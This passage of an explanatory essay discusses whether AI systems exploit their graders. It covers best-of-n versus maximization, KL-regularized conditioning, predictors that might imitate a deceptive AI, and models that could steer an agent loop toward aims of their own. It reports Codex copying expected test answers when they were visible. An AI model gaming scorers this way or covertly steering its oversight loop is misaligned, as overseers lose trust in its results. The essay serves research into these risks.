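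Critics answer that people also choose plans by imagining several and picking the one that seems best, and that a capable AI could hardly avoid doing the same. Turner replies that people consider only a few plans, rather than searching every plan for the one that would impress them most, and can foresee that searching for the most persuasive plan wouldn't lead to a good one. Turner also accepts that the problem can be more or less severe. Someone who picks among three research projects in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but not a disastrous one.

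Best-of-n fits this design only in part, because its generator doesn't need to aim at the score and all the exploiting comes from selection. It fits better when the generator can see how the scorer works. Codex copied the expected answers into its programs when the failure reports showed them, and stopped after the researchers hid the answers and made three other changes. If Turner's argument is right, Codex stopped because it could no longer see the answers, but nobody has tested that change alone. A cleaner experiment would tell two groups of agents about the same harmless bug in a scorer, then tell one group to finish the task and the other to maximize the score. If both groups exploit the bug equally often, telling agents to finish the task doesn't prevent the exploiting.

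Proof checkers also limit Turner's claim. A proof checker is a grader, but an actor that can only submit proofs cannot fool it into accepting a false one. Turner's argument is about plans in the real world, which let the actor influence the grader in other ways.

### Does sampling differ from maximizing?

Turner's critics and defenders also argue about whether a system could avoid this trap by sampling from a generator steered towards good answers. Steering a model towards outputs with some property is called *conditioning*, and can be done, for example, with a prompt or by drawing answers until one passes a test. Maximizing, by contrast, means finding the single highest-scoring answer.

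One side distinguishes picking the best of a few samples from searching all possible outputs, because the two procedures give different results. Suppose a model has to write a 600-token essay praising a company. A program could draw five essays and keep the most positive, which is usually readable. Or it could search every possible text for the highest sum of positivity and log-probability, which might return the word "good" 600 times. A repetitive text can be more probable than any single ordinary essay because there are so few repetitive texts. Say a generator writes one repetitive text with probability 10⁻⁶ and spreads the rest over 10¹² ordinary essays, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹². The repetitive text is a million times more likely than any other single output, but it appears in only about one draw in a million.

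The other side points out that conditioning also solves a maximization problem, though one over whole distributions. Let p be the generator's distribution and q any other. Choose the q that maximizes

E_q[r] − α · KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q[r] is the average score under q and α is the price of moving away from the generator. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the solution, which is the reweighted distribution that soft best-of-n approximates:

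q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, substitute q* into the definition of KL divergence and rearrange:

E_q[r] − α · KL(q ‖ p) = α · log Z − α · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is never positive, so the best choice is q = q*. A strict test has a similar solution. If a share w of the generator's answers pass, the closest distribution that returns only passing answers is the generator's own, restricted to those answers. Its KL divergence from the generator's distribution is log(1/w). If one answer in a million passes, that is 13.8 nats, the same as best-of-n with about 2.7 million draws.

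The penalty applies to a distribution and not to a single text, so a sampled answer can still differ from the highest-scoring one. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes a related point about reinforcement learning for diffusion models, which generate data by reversing a process that destroys it. When this learning is treated as conditioning, it only filters out low-scoring samples instead of searching for high-scoring ones.

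The reply is that sampling outputs that meet an unlikely enough condition gives the same result as optimizing for that condition. Suppose someone presses buttons at random in a video game for 20 minutes and has less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of beating the first boss. Any procedure that samples from the runs that beat the boss must produce skilled play, as an optimizer would. A further objection is that no model learns such a distribution from random play. A million runs of training data would contain no victory, so the data doesn't determine what the model returns when someone asks for one. The equivalence holds for a perfect model of the distribution, but a real model may write nonsense.

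*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem, which arises when a predictor is very good. If someone asks it for a complete solution to AI alignment written next year, it may assign the highest probability to a deceptive AI being the author, and write what that AI would write. Suppose the predictor estimates that people write a text this good once in a billion tries, that one in a million texts of this kind comes from a deceptive AI, and that the AI reaches this standard 1% of the time. The probability that the AI is the author is then 91%. For a standard that people meet 1% of the time and the AI always meets, the probability is only 0.01%. With the same method, asking for something ordinary is therefore much safer than asking for something nearly impossible.

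Experiments show that sampling and unrestricted search differ greatly in practice, because search can find highly rated gibberish that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. But results on BigBench-Hard show that sampling can also amplify a scorer's mistakes, through wrong answers that are fluent.

Divergence doesn't fully predict the outcome either, since Gao and colleagues found different quality curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Hubinger and colleagues report that Gao's team also found that an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the true reward. A decisive experiment would use one generator and one scorer, and reach the same divergence by best-of-n, by a passing threshold and by hill-climbing. If true quality were equal across the three, that would mean it depends on the distance from the generator rather than the method. A test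 of the claim about very unlikely conditions should use theorems that a model proves about once in a million attempts. Researchers could train or prompt the model to produce a proof directly, then check whether it returns valid proofs or nonsense.

### How much of the optimization happens inside the model

Some critics think the focus on the outer loop distracts from the real danger. They expect developers to use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to act, and they expect a capable model to work out how the simple loop around it operates. If the model had aims of its own, it could then write outputs that steer the loop towards them.

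Defenders of language agents answer that this would be hard. A model inside such a system sees separate prompts and forgets each one. It would have to recognise that its outputs drive an agent, plan how to use this, and store the plan where people wouldn't notice it. The critics reply that the model could often tell from its prompt that it was in a loop. If a prompt lists the ideas the model would have tried first and explains why each failed, the model could guess that earlier copies of it had tried them. It also wouldn't need to store a plan if every copy given a similar prompt would come up with the same one.

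Hubinger and colleagues are unsure what reinforcement learning does to a predictive model. The model might still be a predictor, with a condition such as "this is a very helpful assistant" built in. Or training might turn the machinery that the model used to predict agents into machinery for choosing its own actions, and discard the rest. They think it is very hard to tell which has happened. Developers can choose the condition carefully if the model is still a predictor, but if it has become an agent, changing the condition may not change what it pursues.

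*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares training with outer search for a model that draws images from text. The measure is how many images the original model must draw, with a perfect picker choosing among them, to match one image from the trained model. In theory, when images are scored 0 or 1, training with a KL penalty of weight β can make an image at most e^(1/β) times as likely, and it can't produce an image that the original model could never produce. Suppose a model draws a correct image 1% of the time and β is 0.2. Ideal training raises this to 60%, which best-of-n with a perfect picker would match at about 91 draws. In this idealised case, training has much the same effect as a search and stores the result in the weights.

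Real training can also adapt a model to the scorer. Among images that people had labelled correct, every judge in the study that relied on automatic object detection passed far fewer from best-of-16 than from the trained model, probably because training had taught the model to draw objects in a way such software recognises. Someone who inspected only the outer loop would miss this adaptation.

Other results suggest that the loop isn't minor. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and proposes training directly for the best of k answers. Beck and colleagues saw a similar loss on circle packing when they updated the model's weights. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with its tree search than without it.

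A search loop can't supply an ability that the generator lacks, as the Pythia models' results on competitive programming showed. The line between generator and loop is less clear when the model writes its own search programs, as GPT-6 Astra did for ARC-AGI-3.

The available experiments mostly change either the generator or the loop, while the dispute is about how the two combine. A better experiment would take versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and run each alone, with best-of-n, and with hill-climbing. All the runs would use the same scorer, with a known flaw, and researchers would count how often each setup exploits that flaw. If the count rises mainly with training, the critics of the outer loop are right. If it rises mainly with search, even for the untrained version, the loop deserves most of the attention. Training might also multiply the effect of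 search, in which case testing either part alone would underestimate the combined risk.
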